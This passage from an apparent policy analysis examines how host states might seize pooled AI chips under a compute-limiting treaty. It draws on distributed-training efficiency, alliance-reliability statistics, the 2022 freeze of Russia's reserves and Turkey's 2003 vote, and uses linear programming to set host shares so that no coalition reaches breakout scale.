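Power and cooling are harder to arrange than transport. The older servers would draw up to 64 megawatts, and Epoch AI's estimate of 51,000 racks for 10 gigawatts implies about 54 megawatts for the newer ones. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and the 72-chip racks need liquid cooling, so the receiving hall must already have the pipes and pumps. A host taking in three partners' chips would need another 160 to 190 megawatts. In the United States, grid connections above 200 megawatts can take more than 55 months, although xAI initially avoided the wait by using hundreds of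 megawatts of on-site generators.

Installation can be quick if everything is ready. According to Nvidia, xAI's Colossus site, with 100,000 H100s, took 122 days to build, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. That equipment was new, and Nvidia was helping. A coalition would have to dismantle working machines, move them across borders and reassemble them, probably without Nvidia's help.

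Outsiders would see most of this. Satellites would show the new cooling plant and generators at the receiving site, perhaps months ahead. After the seizure, three data centres would go offline while convoys or cargo flights carried their chips away, and other governments would have weeks to respond. The coalition would also have all its chips in one place, under one member's control.

### Counting a remote chip at less than full value

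The treaty drafts do not discount chips for distance, so the calculation here uses an assumed efficiency factor, e. It is the share of its normal work that a chip contributes when it is at a remote site, from 0 for nothing to 1 for no loss. Chips at the largest site count in full:

effective chips = chips at the largest site + e × chips at all other sites

At e = 0.5, four hosts with 50,000 chips each have 50,000 + 0.5 × 150,000 = 125,000 effective chips. They need three more hosts, each adding 25,000, to reach 200,000, so the coalition threshold rises from four to seven.

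Published results suggest a range for e. Epoch AI's dedicated fibre network loses at most about 5 per cent. Its estimate for DiLoCo implies an e of 0.6 to 0.7 for coalitions of four to eight sites, if time lost to communication is small. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) finds that single chips on home-grade connections of 100 megabits per second spend only 36 per cent of their time computing, which is a pessimistic value because data centres have much better connections. Inside one building, iXBT's *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) reports that Nvidia tripled a cluster to 12,288 chips and kept 98.2 per cent of the expected speed.

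| e | Basis | Effective chips, four hosts | Hosts needed for 200,000 | Time for four hosts to match Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All chips in one place | 200,000 | 4 | 29 days |
| 0.95 | Dedicated fibre | 192,500 | 5 | 30 days |
| 0.65 | DiLoCo, Epoch AI's estimate | 147,500 | 6 | 39 days |
| 0.5 | Cautious assumption | 125,000 | 7 | 46 days |
| 0.36 | Home-grade connections | 104,000 | 10 | 56 days |

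Below an e of about 0.27, even all 12 hosts together would fall short.

The number of hosts needed is a misleading measure here, because hosts can run longer instead of adding partners. At e = 0.95 the threshold rises from four to five only because four hosts had reached exactly 200,000, and in practice those four would run for one more day. Even at e = 0.5, four hosts can finish without new partners if nobody stops them for 46 days. Distance adds 17 days to their run. If other governments need two months to act, four hosts are enough at every value in the table. An agreement that relies on a threshold of seven would depend on a technical limitation that researchers are working hard to remove, so a cautious designer would set e at 1.

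If the coalition can train remotely at e = 0.5, moving the chips is worthwhile only if they are out of use for less than the same 17 days, or about 23 if the receiving host trains on its own chips in the meantime. Colossus took 19 days to go from first rack to training, under far better conditions. At e = 0.65, the 17-day limit falls to about 10 days. Unless the links are very poor or someone cuts them, the coalition would do better to leave the chips where they are.

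### Work that needs no fast links

Some work loses almost nothing when the chips are far apart. Copies of a finished model send only text, so the 25,000 copies that four hosts could run would do as much work in four countries as in one. Hosts can also divide a research programme and run separate experiments at each site. For this kind of work, e is close to 1 and the threshold stays at four hosts.

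Reinforcement learning, now a large part of how companies train reasoning models, falls mostly into this group. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Generating the attempts doesn't require fast links, and the model used can be a few updates out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 training run by the company Prime Intellect, more than 800 machines shared the work, and Epoch AI reports that those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

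A coalition of five equal hosts could copy that division exactly, with one country training and four generating attempts. The training country would have to send only updated weights to the other four, which would send back only text. As more of the compute in a large project goes to reinforcement learning, the average e rises towards 1 even if DiLoCo does not improve. Bandwidth limits would not prevent this, because their designers leave room for text.

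### Carnegie's judgement, a year and a half later

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubted that merging existing data centres would be straightforward, but did not say which part would be difficult. The estimates of power and installation time support their doubt if they meant physically gathering the chips, but training runs since then have weakened it if they meant linking the sites. Easier linking strengthens their case for limiting the total number of chips.

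They also observed that many of the countries buying chips were short of skilled people, and this may now be the strongest part of the case. Macrocosmos's first system, launched in June 2025, collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. The team needed more than 750 experiments over most of a year before it attempted Orion-100B. A government that began learning distributed training only after seizing a data centre would probably waste its first months.

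But a government that planned ahead could practise. Macrocosmos ran over 700 of its experiments on a model of 1.5 billion weights, and each used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP on average, judging by the tokens it reports. That is a fiftieth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The draft's ban on research into more capable AI might still cover such work, but the compute thresholds would not help inspectors find it.

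## Which groups of host states could act together?

Slow links between countries would delay four cooperating hosts by a few weeks at most, so the protection from spreading chips out depends mainly on whether the hosts would cooperate. A feasible coalition is a group of states that could realistically agree, or be made, to seize their chips together. A host with no use for the compute could be made to join by a patron it cannot refuse.

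The coalition threshold of four in the 12-host example does not distinguish between the 495 possible groups of four hosts. Most would mix governments that distrust each other or have few dealings. Four neighbours that rely on the same foreign army are far more dangerous. A list of feasible coalitions identifies the dangerous groups. It also works when hosts hold unequal shares or own chips outside the pool.

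Designers need to list only the largest groups of host states that would act together, because if one of these groups holds too few chips, so does every smaller group inside it. The list can therefore be short, even though twelve hosts form 4,095 possible groups of all sizes.

The simplest entry on a list of possible groups is a bloc, a set of hosts so closely aligned that they count as one actor. Not every state fits into one bloc. The UAE, for example, buys American chips but could turn back to Chinese suppliers. A host like that belongs on the list twice, once with each possible patron.

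### Why correlation matters more than number

Suppose each of the 12 hosts has a 2 per cent chance of seizing its chips in any given year, and each decides without regard to the others. The 2 per cent is invented for the arithmetic. The chance that exactly k hosts seize in the same year is

C(12, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(12 − k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k hosts from 12. Adding up the terms gives the chance of at least one seizure, at least two, and so on.

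| Hosts that seize in the same year | Chance per year if hosts are independent |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 21.5% |
| At least 2 | 2.3% |
| At least 3 | 0.15% |
| At least 4 | 0.007% |

At least one host would break the agreement about once every five years, but four would break it in the same year only about once every 14,000 years. This is why spreading chips over many hosts looks safe.

Suppose five of the hosts form a bloc with a 1 per cent chance each year of acting as one. That is half the risk assumed for a single host, but about 140 times the 0.007 per cent for independent hosts. Over ten years it adds up to nearly 10 per cent. Independent hosts would pose the same risk only if each had about a 7.6 per cent chance of acting each year.

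Analysts who rated the 12 hosts one at a time would not detect a bloc. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of seizing compute with the others and about a 1 per cent chance of seizing it alone, its total risk is about 2 per cent, the same as it would be without the bloc.

The independent figure is a little too high because it includes hosts that happen to act months apart without cooperating. But full independence is unrealistic, even among states with no ties. If one host seized its chips and the agreement seemed about to collapse, the others would have a new reason to seize theirs. News of an AI breakthrough could tempt all 12 in the same week. Sorting hosts into blocs does not address such shocks, so a careful designer would leave some margin for them.

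### Tests for putting states in one bloc

Two hosts belong in the same bloc if one government could get both to act within the time a breakout takes, which is about a month in the example. Pressure that takes years to hurt a host cannot force a sudden seizure, but it can help a government get the host's consent in advance.

Treaty alliances are the easiest ties to check, because the texts are mostly public. The ATOP dataset covers military alliances since 1815. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, uses it to count 178 defence alliances that were active at some point between 1945 and 2003. However, treaties are only a rough guide to which states could act together. When Honduras and El Salvador fought each other in 1969, the United States had promised to defend both. Two hosts with such a quarrel would be unlikely to plan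 a seizure together, but both might still obey the same patron. States can also support one another without a treaty, which scholars call alignment.

Shared command or basing makes it easier for a patron to seize the chips. A patron with troops already in the host country could use them to take the data centre while the local government stood aside. Officers who work in a joint headquarters also have secure channels for planning and can meet without arousing suspicion.

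How quickly a supplier can put pressure on a dependent state varies with what it supplies. A state that imports its electricity or gas from a neighbour would feel a cut within days. An air force that cannot get spare parts declines over months. A chip embargo is slower still, because the chips already installed keep working for years. Energy is therefore the strongest of these ties for forcing a quick seizure. The supplier can also use this pressure to prevent a seizure, so it matters whether the supplier might want one.

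A state can be vulnerable to a patron's threats without being on friendly terms with it. A small state may fear a neighbour's army, owe the neighbour money, or have a ruler who depends on foreign protection. This kind of tie is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because the threat may never be put in writing.

Plans for new data centres could create hosts that meet several of these tests at once. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy with Teddy Tawil, 2026) proposes that democracies combine their land, power, capital and supply chains to build AI infrastructure together. It estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and notes that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. The plan is meant to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian rivals, not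 to guard a pool of compute. If it worked, many more countries would host chips, but most of them would be American allies, so the number of blocs would hardly change.

### How often allies keep their promises

Members of a bloc may not obey it. The best statistics on whether allies keep their promises come from wars. For each war on a list, researchers find the treaty allies of the countries that fought, check whether the treaty's terms applied, and record whether each ally did what it had promised. Each pairing of an alliance with a war is one case.

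Two studies from the 1980s found that allies kept their commitments only 27 and 23 per cent of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected that these figures ignored the treaties' terms. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many do not require the ally to fight. For wars up to 1945, they counted only the cases in which a specific promise applied and found that allies kept it 74.5 per cent of the time. Leeds's follow-up, *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), found a rate of about 75 per cent.

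*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018) updated the data and extended them to 2003. The rate at which states fulfilled their alliance commitments fell to 50 per cent, and it differed sharply between earlier and later periods. Storm gives the paper's figure for defence pacts alone as 41.18 per cent.

Storm's counts suggest that the share of promises allies kept fell from 61 per cent before 1945 to 14 per cent afterwards. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain 59 cases before 1945 and 43 from then on. The figure of 41.18 per cent fits 42 kept promises out of these 102. Storm also cites a rate of 13.95 per cent, which is 6 out of 43. If that is the rate for the later period, allies kept the other 36 promises in the 59 earlier cases.

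These rates greatly affect the bloc of five. Suppose a patron orders all five hosts to seize the chips they host and needs four to comply, since four together hold the breakout quantity of 200,000 chips. If each host obeys with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least four obey is 5r⁴(1 − r) + r⁵.

| Assumed chance that each host obeys | Basis | Chance that at least four of five obey |
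|---|---|---|
| 74.5% | Leeds and colleagues, to 1945 | 62% |
| 50% | Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 1816–2003 | 19% |
| 41.18% | Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 10% |
| 13.95% | Defence pacts, apparently since 1945 | 0.2% |

Allies watch each other, so their choices would not be independent. If all five always made the same choice, the chance in each row would equal the rate in its first column, such as 50 per cent instead of 19. The table is therefore more useful for showing how sensitive the answer is than for predicting what a bloc would do.

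### Joining a war and joining a seizure

Even as a measure of how allies behave in war, the data have serious gaps. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having joined a war only if it lost at least 100 soldiers in battle or sent at least 1,000 troops. Storm objects that this rule excludes arms deliveries, military bases and political support. The rule implies that the United States has kept none of its alliance commitments since 1945, although most of those alliances have lasted.

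Wars also test an unusual sample of alliances. By Storm's count, only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a test, against 53 per cent in the earlier period. Aggressors tend to pick on countries whose allies look unreliable, and alliances strong enough to deter attack never enter the data, so allies look less reliable than they are. Nieman and Gibler describe an opposite bias for democracies, which may seem to be better allies only because they live in peaceful surroundings, where nobody calls on their promises.

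A seizure is easier to join than a war. The host sends police to a building on its own soil instead of risking soldiers' lives abroad, and it may only have to stand aside while the patron's staff take over. It could also receive a copy of the resulting model, a reward that few wars offer. An ally that refused to fight in a war might agree to join a seizure.

Other differences make a seizure harder to join. A host that seizes pooled chips breaks a promise, whereas an ally that fights beside its partner honours its commitment. Defence pacts apply when someone attacks a member, but a seizure would be the patron's own project, which allies are often reluctant to support. ISSF's *Article Review 112*, a scholarly review of "Divided Priorities", summarises research finding that allies frequently opposed their patrons' military interventions and that most offered little support. The allies that objected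 feared that a costly campaign would leave the patron unable to defend them. A summary in Air University's *Historic Case Studies of US Allies Neglecting Treaty Obligations* describes how Japan repeatedly resisted American pressure to provide direct military support in the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War.

So the war statistics could be too high or too low for a seizure. Two cases outside the datasets more closely resemble a seizure, because in both a leading power asked its allies to use something on their own territory.

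### Russia's reserves in 2022

Central banks hold reserves of gold and foreign currency partly to support their own currencies in a crisis. Before 2022, Russia had spread its reserves over several countries, as a designer might spread a pool of chips. After annexing Crimea in 2014, it moved a lot of money out of the United States, according to American officials quoted in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on New Economic Restrictive Measures* (2022).

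The Bank of Russia (2022) valued its holdings at $585.3 billion on 30 June 2021 and published their geographical distribution.

| Location | Share of reserves | Blocked in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold in Russia | 21.7% | No |
| China | 13.8% | No |
| France | 12.2% | Yes |
| Japan | 10.0% | Yes |
| Germany | 9.5% | Yes |
| United States | 6.6% | Yes |
| International institutions | 5.0% | In part, through the American ban on dollar transactions |
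| United Kingdom | 4.5% | Yes |
| Austria | 3.0% | Yes |
| Canada | 2.8% | Yes |
| Others | 10.7% | Varied |

No foreign country held more than about a seventh of the total, and the country Russia feared most held a fifteenth. But the seven countries marked "yes" together held 48.6 per cent, or about $284 billion. Interfax's *CBR has taken no gold out of Russia* reports that Russia's finance minister later said sanctions had cut off $300 billion of about $640 billion.

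The hosts acted over one weekend, but American officials said the allied governments had been planning since November, in dozens of calls and meetings. On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion of Ukraine, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission promised to stop Russia using its reserves to blunt their sanctions (European Commission, *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures*, 2022). Each government used its own law to carry out the shared plan. The European Union imposed its restrictions on the night of 27 February, and the American order followed the next day (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia*, 2022). Canada issued its own ban, with immediate effect (Government of Canada, *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions*, 2022).

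The officials said Russia tried to move its money that weekend, but too late. It kept its gold and its Chinese assets, an estimated third of the total according to Proto Thema's *Who holds Russia's central bank reserves* (2022). Political alignment separated the hosts that froze the money from China, which did not. Grouping hosts by military alliance would have been less accurate, since Austria belongs to none but joined the freeze as an EU member.

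Russia's published map also hid how concentrated its reserves were. The Bank of Russia sorted its assets by the home country of the bond issuer or the institution holding the deposit, and Belgium was not among the countries it named. Yet the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports that Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions, had 204 billion euros of the immobilised money, nearly all of the roughly 210 billion that Dawn gives for the whole EU. French bonds owned by Russia could be held in a Brussels depository, where Belgium's government could block their sale. A register of pooled chips could mislead in the same way if it listed them by their owner's nationality instead of by the state whose police control the site.

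The group also held together. Until December 2025, all 27 EU members had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, according to SIEPS (2025), a Swedish research institute. They did so each time, even though Hungary and Slovakia had better relations with Moscow than the others. On 12 December, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) moved the freeze to a legal basis that allows a qualified majority to decide. A compute coalition would need to last only a month or two.

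A freeze is easier than a breakout, though. The governments only had to forbid transactions, and the shares they froze did not have to work together. They were also responding to an invasion they had jointly condemned, whereas hosts that seized compute would be the ones breaking the rules. The case is good evidence that aligned hosts can plan together for months and then act within days, but much weaker evidence that they would want to seize chips.

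### Turkey's vote in 2003

In early 2003 the United States wanted to send 62,000 troops to Turkey, a NATO ally, to open a northern front against Iraq. In return it offered $6 billion in aid, some of which could have supported $24 billion in loan guarantees, according to *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress (Migdalovitz 2003). Turkey was recovering from its worst recession in 50 years, so it looked as though it could not easily refuse.

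The cabinet had unanimously sent the motion to parliament, where the government's party held 363 of the 550 seats. On 1 March, 264 members voted for it, 250 voted against and 19 abstained, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. The constitution required a majority of the 533 members present, or 267 votes, so the motion failed by three.

Migdalovitz traces Turkey's refusal to domestic politics. The party's leaders allowed a free vote, and 99 of their own members voted against them. The army did not publicly back the motion before the vote, and the president questioned whether it was constitutional. Turkey's ambassador in Washington put public opposition to the war at 95 per cent. By refusing, Turkey lost the large aid package, though it later received $1 billion.

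Turkey did agree to a less demanding request. On 20 March, 19 days after refusing to take in American troops, its parliament voted 332 to 202 to let American warplanes cross its airspace (RFE/RL, 2003). A patron that could not persuade a host to carry out a seizure might still persuade it to keep its police from intervening.

Turkey's parliament could stop the deployment because the constitution required it to approve foreign troops. A cabinet that can send police into a data centre without a vote would not face that obstacle until after the seizure. Sorting host states into blocs therefore requires knowing who inside each state could block a seizure, and whether they would find out in time.

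### The 12 hosts in blocs

Suppose that the example's 12 hosts fall into blocs of five, three and two, plus two hosts aligned with nobody. As before, each host has 50,000 chips. The blocs then hold 250,000, 150,000 and 100,000, and the two single hosts hold 50,000 each. The effective threshold is the number of independent decisions needed to reach the breakout quantity, B, once each bloc counts as one. To find it, add up the blocs' chips from the largest bloc down until the total reaches B:

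effective threshold = smallest m such that S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ ≥ B

where S₁ is the number of chips in the largest bloc, S₂ the number in the next largest, and so on.

| Who acts | Chips | Independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc of five | 250,000 | 1 |
| Bloc of three and bloc of two | 250,000 | 2 |
| Bloc of three and one single host | 200,000 | 2 |
| Bloc of two and both single hosts | 200,000 | 3 |

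With B at 200,000, the coalition threshold is still four, but the effective threshold is one because the bloc of five has more than enough chips. If one member refused, as Turkey did, the other four would still have 200,000. If two refused, the remaining three would have 150,000 and could match Grok 4's training run in 39 days instead of 29.

The other combinations matter less but are not negligible. If each bloc and single host outside the five has a 2 per cent yearly chance of seizing and decides independently, the last three rows together have a chance of about 0.12 per cent a year, 17 times the figure for 12 independent hosts. These combinations also need governments in different blocs to trust each other, and a designer could exclude any that pair open enemies.

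The list depends on B as well as on politics. If better algorithms cut B by a factor of three in a year, to 67,000, the blocs of three and two could each break out alone. With 50,000 chips from outside the pool, the bloc of three could break out today.

If designers wrongly treat a bloc as independent hosts, the protection may disappear. The opposite mistake is less serious because it only limits the combined share of independent hosts needlessly. If designers mistook the bloc of five for two separate blocs, of three and two, they would calculate an effective threshold of two when the true figure was one. The Turkish vote is therefore a weak argument for leaving a doubtful ally off the list, since three more votes would have reversed it.

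### Who would draw up the list?

The MIRI draft does not divide the pool among host states, so it assigns nobody to decide which hosts to count as a single bloc. Its Technical Body could add up the chips in each bloc, but its inspectors and engineers have no special knowledge of which governments would obey a foreign power. Intelligence services know more, but they answer to governments with an interest in the result. If the United States and China drew up the list of blocs together, each would be more willing to name the other's friends as a bloc than its own.

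The agreement could avoid this problem by listing any group that either power names. States listed wrongly would lose some hosting rights and might resent it, but this would not weaken the agreement. Either power could still abuse the rule to keep data centres away from its rival's partners, so designers would need to limit the number of entries or allow appeals.

A formula would be more neutral than judging each state's loyalty. The agreement could, for example, count all states joined by a mutual defence treaty as one bloc. But this would miss states that act together without a treaty, as Austria did with its partners in 2022, and hosts that a patron controls by threats. It would also treat vague promises like firm ones. Storm points out that most American bilateral defence treaties only require each party to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

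Publishing the list would offend the states on it, because naming five hosts as a bloc would imply that their governments would follow a patron state's orders. Some might refuse to host chips under that description, and the patron might welcome it as recognition of its sphere of influence. If the list were secret, a host could not contest its entry, and other states could still guess the entries from the allocation of chips, for example if the five hosts received smaller shares than the other seven.

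Publication also gives useful information to an adversary. A month after the freeze, the Bank of Russia suspended its reports on how it managed its reserves, citing the risk of sanctions (*Disclosure of Russia's international reserves*, 2022). A would-be patron could use a public list of blocs and a public register of chips to work out exactly which extra host to court. A compromise would be to publish the rules and each host's limit but keep the judgements about particular governments confidential. Member states would then have to trust whoever made those judgements.

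The list would also go out of date as governments change. Migdalovitz notes that much American diplomacy before the Turkish vote had focused on a government that lost power in November 2002. The new government had been in office for about three months when the motion failed, and the result surprised both the Turkish and American governments. An election can move a host into or out of a bloc overnight, but moving its 50,000 chips to a site with enough power and cooling could take months.

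## How should chips be placed so that every feasible coalition falls short?

With a list of feasible coalitions and a value for the breakout quantity, B, a designer can work out how many chips each host may hold. No coalition on the list may reach B, counting the pooled chips on its members' soil and any others they control:

pooled chips + chips outside the pool < B, for every feasible coalition

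Placing no chips in any host state would satisfy this rule, so the designer also wants the pool to be as large as the rule allows. Owners would have to switch off or destroy any chips beyond that limit.

None of the treaty drafts sets host shares this way. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes spreading the project's data centres over the founding members, with half of them in the United States, mainly because this would make the United States more likely to join. To stop the United States from taking over the project, it relies on kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. The formulas and worked examples below are original and apply standard mathematics to the 12-host example. No treaty body has checked them.

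### Equal shares

The simplest plan gives every host the same number of chips. If n hosts divide a pool of X chips equally, each holds X/n, and

coalition threshold = B ÷ (X/n), rounded up

In the example, the threshold is 200,000 ÷ 50,000, or four hosts. Spreading the same 600,000 chips over 24 hosts would give each 25,000 and raise the threshold to eight.

Blockchain engineers use almost the same formula. A blockchain is a record that many computers, called nodes, keep jointly, and a large enough group of dishonest nodes can block or corrupt it. In *Advancing Blockchain Scalability*, Assmann and Burri (2024) ask how many countries would have to collude to stall a shard, which is one of the groups into which their network divides its nodes. If a shard has 13 nodes and a third of them can stall it, five countries would have to collude when each hosts one node, and three when each hosts two.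 The formula gives a minimum, so the actual number can be higher. If only one country hosted two nodes and 11 others hosted one each, stalling the shard would take four countries.

Equal shares fail in the example because the bloc of five holds 250,000 chips, more than B. Adding hosts does not help if the blocs grow in proportion. With 24 hosts, ten of them in the largest bloc, that bloc would still hold 250,000. For any five equal shares to fall short of B, each host would have to hold fewer than 40,000 chips, for a total of fewer than 480,000.

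*Defining Decentralization* (2026) describes the same mistake in blockchain statistics. The usual measure is the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of entities that together control the system, and the paper objects that such measures record what each participant holds but not how participants depend on one another. Assmann and Burri partly meet the objection by labelling each node with its country, owner, data centre and data centre provider, and setting a separate limit for each label. A chip agreement could add the bloc as another label, but that label would be harder to check. Assmann and Burri suggest testing a node's declared location by timing how long a signal takes to return, but no comparable test exists for whether a government would obey a patron.

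### Equal shares for blocs

The example has five independent actors: the blocs of five, three and two, and the two lone hosts. Dividing 600,000 chips equally among them gives 120,000 each.

| Actor | Chips per host, equal shares | Total, equal shares | Chips per host, shares by bloc | Total, shares by bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc of five | 50,000 | 250,000 | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| Bloc of three | 50,000 | 150,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
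| Bloc of two | 50,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Each lone host | 50,000 | 50,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

No bloc can now break out alone, but any two together hold 240,000 chips, which is enough, so the effective threshold rises from one bloc to two. The bloc of five states would need 48 days to match Grok 4's training run, compared with 23 days if every state held an equal share of the chips.

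Under the new division, two lone hosts acting together also reach 240,000, so the coalition threshold, which counts hosts, falls from four to two. A lone host could now match Grok 4's run in 48 days instead of 116. If other governments needed 60 days to respond, B would be about 100,000, and each of the five actors could break out alone.

We can judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile using the invented probabilities from earlier, 1 per cent a year for the bloc of five and 2 per cent for each of the other four actors. Under equal shares, the yearly chance that some group seizes at least 200,000 chips is about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the bloc of five. Allocating shares by bloc lowers that chance to about 0.3 per cent, even though the risk from groups that exclude the bloc of five roughly doubles, from 0.12 to 0.23 per cent, because the lone hosts and smaller blocs hold more chips.

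The effective threshold is the Nakamoto coefficient with blocs in place of single entities. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that the coefficient describes only the largest holders, and the effective threshold shares this weakness. An effective threshold of two could mean that only one pair of blocs can reach B, or that every pair can. With shares of 120,000, all ten pairs reach B. If some of those pairs are bitter enemies, the designer can do better by listing the plausible pairs.

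A designer could put a larger share of a bloc's 120,000 chips in a member country whose parliament could block a seizure, as Turkey's parliament blocked the deployment of American troops in 2003. The bloc's total would stay the same, but its patron would find the chips harder to collect.

### The largest safe pool

Suppose there are m separate blocs, counting each lone host as a bloc, and the agreement must survive collusion by any t of them. However the designer divides the pool, the t largest blocs hold at least the fraction t/m of it, because their average share cannot be smaller than the overall average. That amount must stay below B, so tX/m < B, or

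X < mB/t

Dividing the chips equally among blocs gets as close to this ceiling as any division can. With five blocs and B at 200,000, the pool must stay below 1,000,000 chips to keep any one bloc short of B, and below 500,000 to keep any two short. The example's 600,000 chips are few enough to stop one bloc but not two.

| Separate blocs | Ceiling if any one may act | Ceiling if any two may collude | Ceiling if any three may collude |
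|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 333,000 |
| 7 | 1,400,000 | 700,000 | 467,000 |
| 12 | 2,400,000 | 1,200,000 | 800,000 |

To keep all 600,000 chips and ensure that no two blocs together hold a breakout-scale share, the agreement would need at least seven blocs. If the chips were split evenly among seven, each bloc would hold about 86,000 and any two would hold about 171,000. Finding two more governments that answer to none of the existing patrons could be harder than finding two more sites.

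A new host improves safety only if it raises the ceiling. Assmann and Burri apply a similar test to networks, counting a candidate node as useful only if adding it reduces the number of further nodes needed. A sixth member of the bloc of five would not raise the ceiling, no matter how good its power supply or how trusted its inspectors. A truly unaligned host would raise it by 200,000 chips if the agreement guards against one bloc, or by 100,000 if it guards against two.

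Chips that the blocs control outside the pool lower the ceiling. If the blocs control O such chips in total, the ceiling becomes mB/t − O, as long as no bloc has so many that its pooled share would have to be negative. If each of the five blocs had 50,000 hidden chips, the ceilings would fall to 750,000 and 250,000. A bloc that already controls 200,000 chips outside the pool can break out with no pooled chips at all. Placement cannot stop such a bloc, so the designer would have to take it off the list and rely on some other way of stopping it.

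### Coalitions that overlap

The ceiling formula assumes that every host belongs to exactly one bloc. Some hosts could join more than one patron, as the UAE might, so coalitions on the real list can overlap. Designers can still find the best placement with a linear programme, a standard method that would choose the number of chips for each host to make the total as large as possible while limiting the sum held by each coalition. For 12 hosts, an ordinary computer could solve it at once, even with every possible group on the list.

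Suppose one of the example's two lone hosts might side with either the bloc of five or the bloc of three. The list then contains four coalitions: the bloc of five with this swing host, the bloc of three with the swing host, the bloc of two, and the other lone host. The largest safe pool is just under 800,000 chips, which the programme reaches by giving the swing host none. Each chip the swing host receives counts towards two coalitions, so giving it 40,000 would lower the ceiling to 760,000. With that allocation, a designer who kept the pool at 600,000 could hold every coalition to 160,000.

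Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme that gives the tightest upper limit on the answer. Here the dual assigns a weight to each coalition so that, for every host, the weights of the coalitions containing it add up to at least one. The weighted sum of the coalitions' chips then counts every chip in the pool at least once. Since each coalition holds fewer than B chips, the pool is smaller than B times the total weight. In the swing-host case, a weight of one on each of the four coalitions covers every host, so the pool cannot reach 4B, or 800,000 chips.

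Any set of weights that covers all the hosts gives a valid limit, and the smallest such limit always equals the largest pool the programme can find. Finding the largest pool is a fractional packing problem, and finding the smallest limit is a fractional covering problem. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) states the equality for pairs, and Gadouleau, Mertzios and Zamaraev (2019), in *Linear Programming complementation and its application to fractional graph theory*, state it for groups of any size. They also note that the packing has no upper limit if some element belongs to no group. A designer who left a host off the list of coalitions because nobody would collude with it would therefore allow it unlimited chips. Every host must appear in at least one coalition, even if it is the only member. If one coalition contains all the hosts, the pool can never reach B.

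The weights also show how much each entry on the list limits the pool. If the best set of weights gives an entry zero, removing it would not enlarge the pool. This could help settle appeals if an agreement lists any group named by either the United States or China. For example, if one of them insisted that the blocs of three and two might act together, the five-bloc ceiling would fall from 1,000,000 chips to 800,000. Negotiators could then discuss whether guarding against that possibility justifies giving up 200,000 chips, which is easier to settle than whether the suspicion is insulting.

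Overlaps can also come from the companies that run the sites. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value, an initial estimate based on public data. The paper treats operators as a way for a government to enforce its rules abroad. An order to a company is weaker than control of the local police, but an operator's staff could prepare a site for a takeover or run it afterwards. A cautious list of coalitions would include one for each major power, covering all the pooled chips that its companies operate in any country.

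### A ring of five hosts

In another example, five hosts form a ring and each would collude only with the neighbour on either side, so the feasible coalitions are the five neighbouring pairs. Each pair must hold fewer than B chips. Adding up these five limits counts each host twice, so 2X < 5B and the pool X must stay below 2.5B. Giving each host just under B/2 chips brings the pool as close to that ceiling as possible. If B is 200,000, each host would hold almost 100,000 chips and the pool would approach 500,000.

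The dual gives the same answer with a weight of one half on every pair. Each host belongs to two pairs, so its weights add up to one, and the total weight is 2.5. Whole-number weights give a looser limit of 3B, because covering five hosts takes three whole pairs. A designer who gave each chosen host nearly 200,000 chips could choose only two hosts, since no two can be neighbours, for a pool of nearly 2B. The true ceiling of 2.5B requires fractional shares.

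Linear programmes like this one also describe a game, as Gadouleau and colleagues explain. One player hides a chip with one of the hosts, and the other, the seeker, names a coalition and wins if the chip is there. In the ring, the seeker wins 40 per cent of the time if both play as well as possible. This means that however the chips are placed, some neighbouring pair will hold at least 40 per cent of the pool, so the pool is safe only if 40 per cent of it is less than B.

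Their main theorem concerns a mirror image of the programme, finding the smallest pool that always leaves a given number of chips outside every coalition. The same proportions are best for both problems. In the ring, the hosts outside any colluding pair would keep at least B if the pool were at least 5B/3, or about 333,000 chips. With 80,000 chips per host, a pair would seize 160,000 and the other three would still have 240,000. The remaining members might need those chips to respond to a seizure, but 240,000 would also be enough for a breakout if the three later came under one patron.

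The ceiling for a ring of five hosts in which only neighbours may collude is 5B/2, the same as when any two of the five may collude. But if the designer learned that hosts 5 and 1 had quarrelled and would never cooperate, the ring would become a line and the ceiling would rise to 3B. The programme would reach it by giving hosts 1, 3 and 5 almost 200,000 chips each and the other two none. If hosts 1 and 5 then reconciled, they would hold nearly 400,000 chips between them, about twice B.

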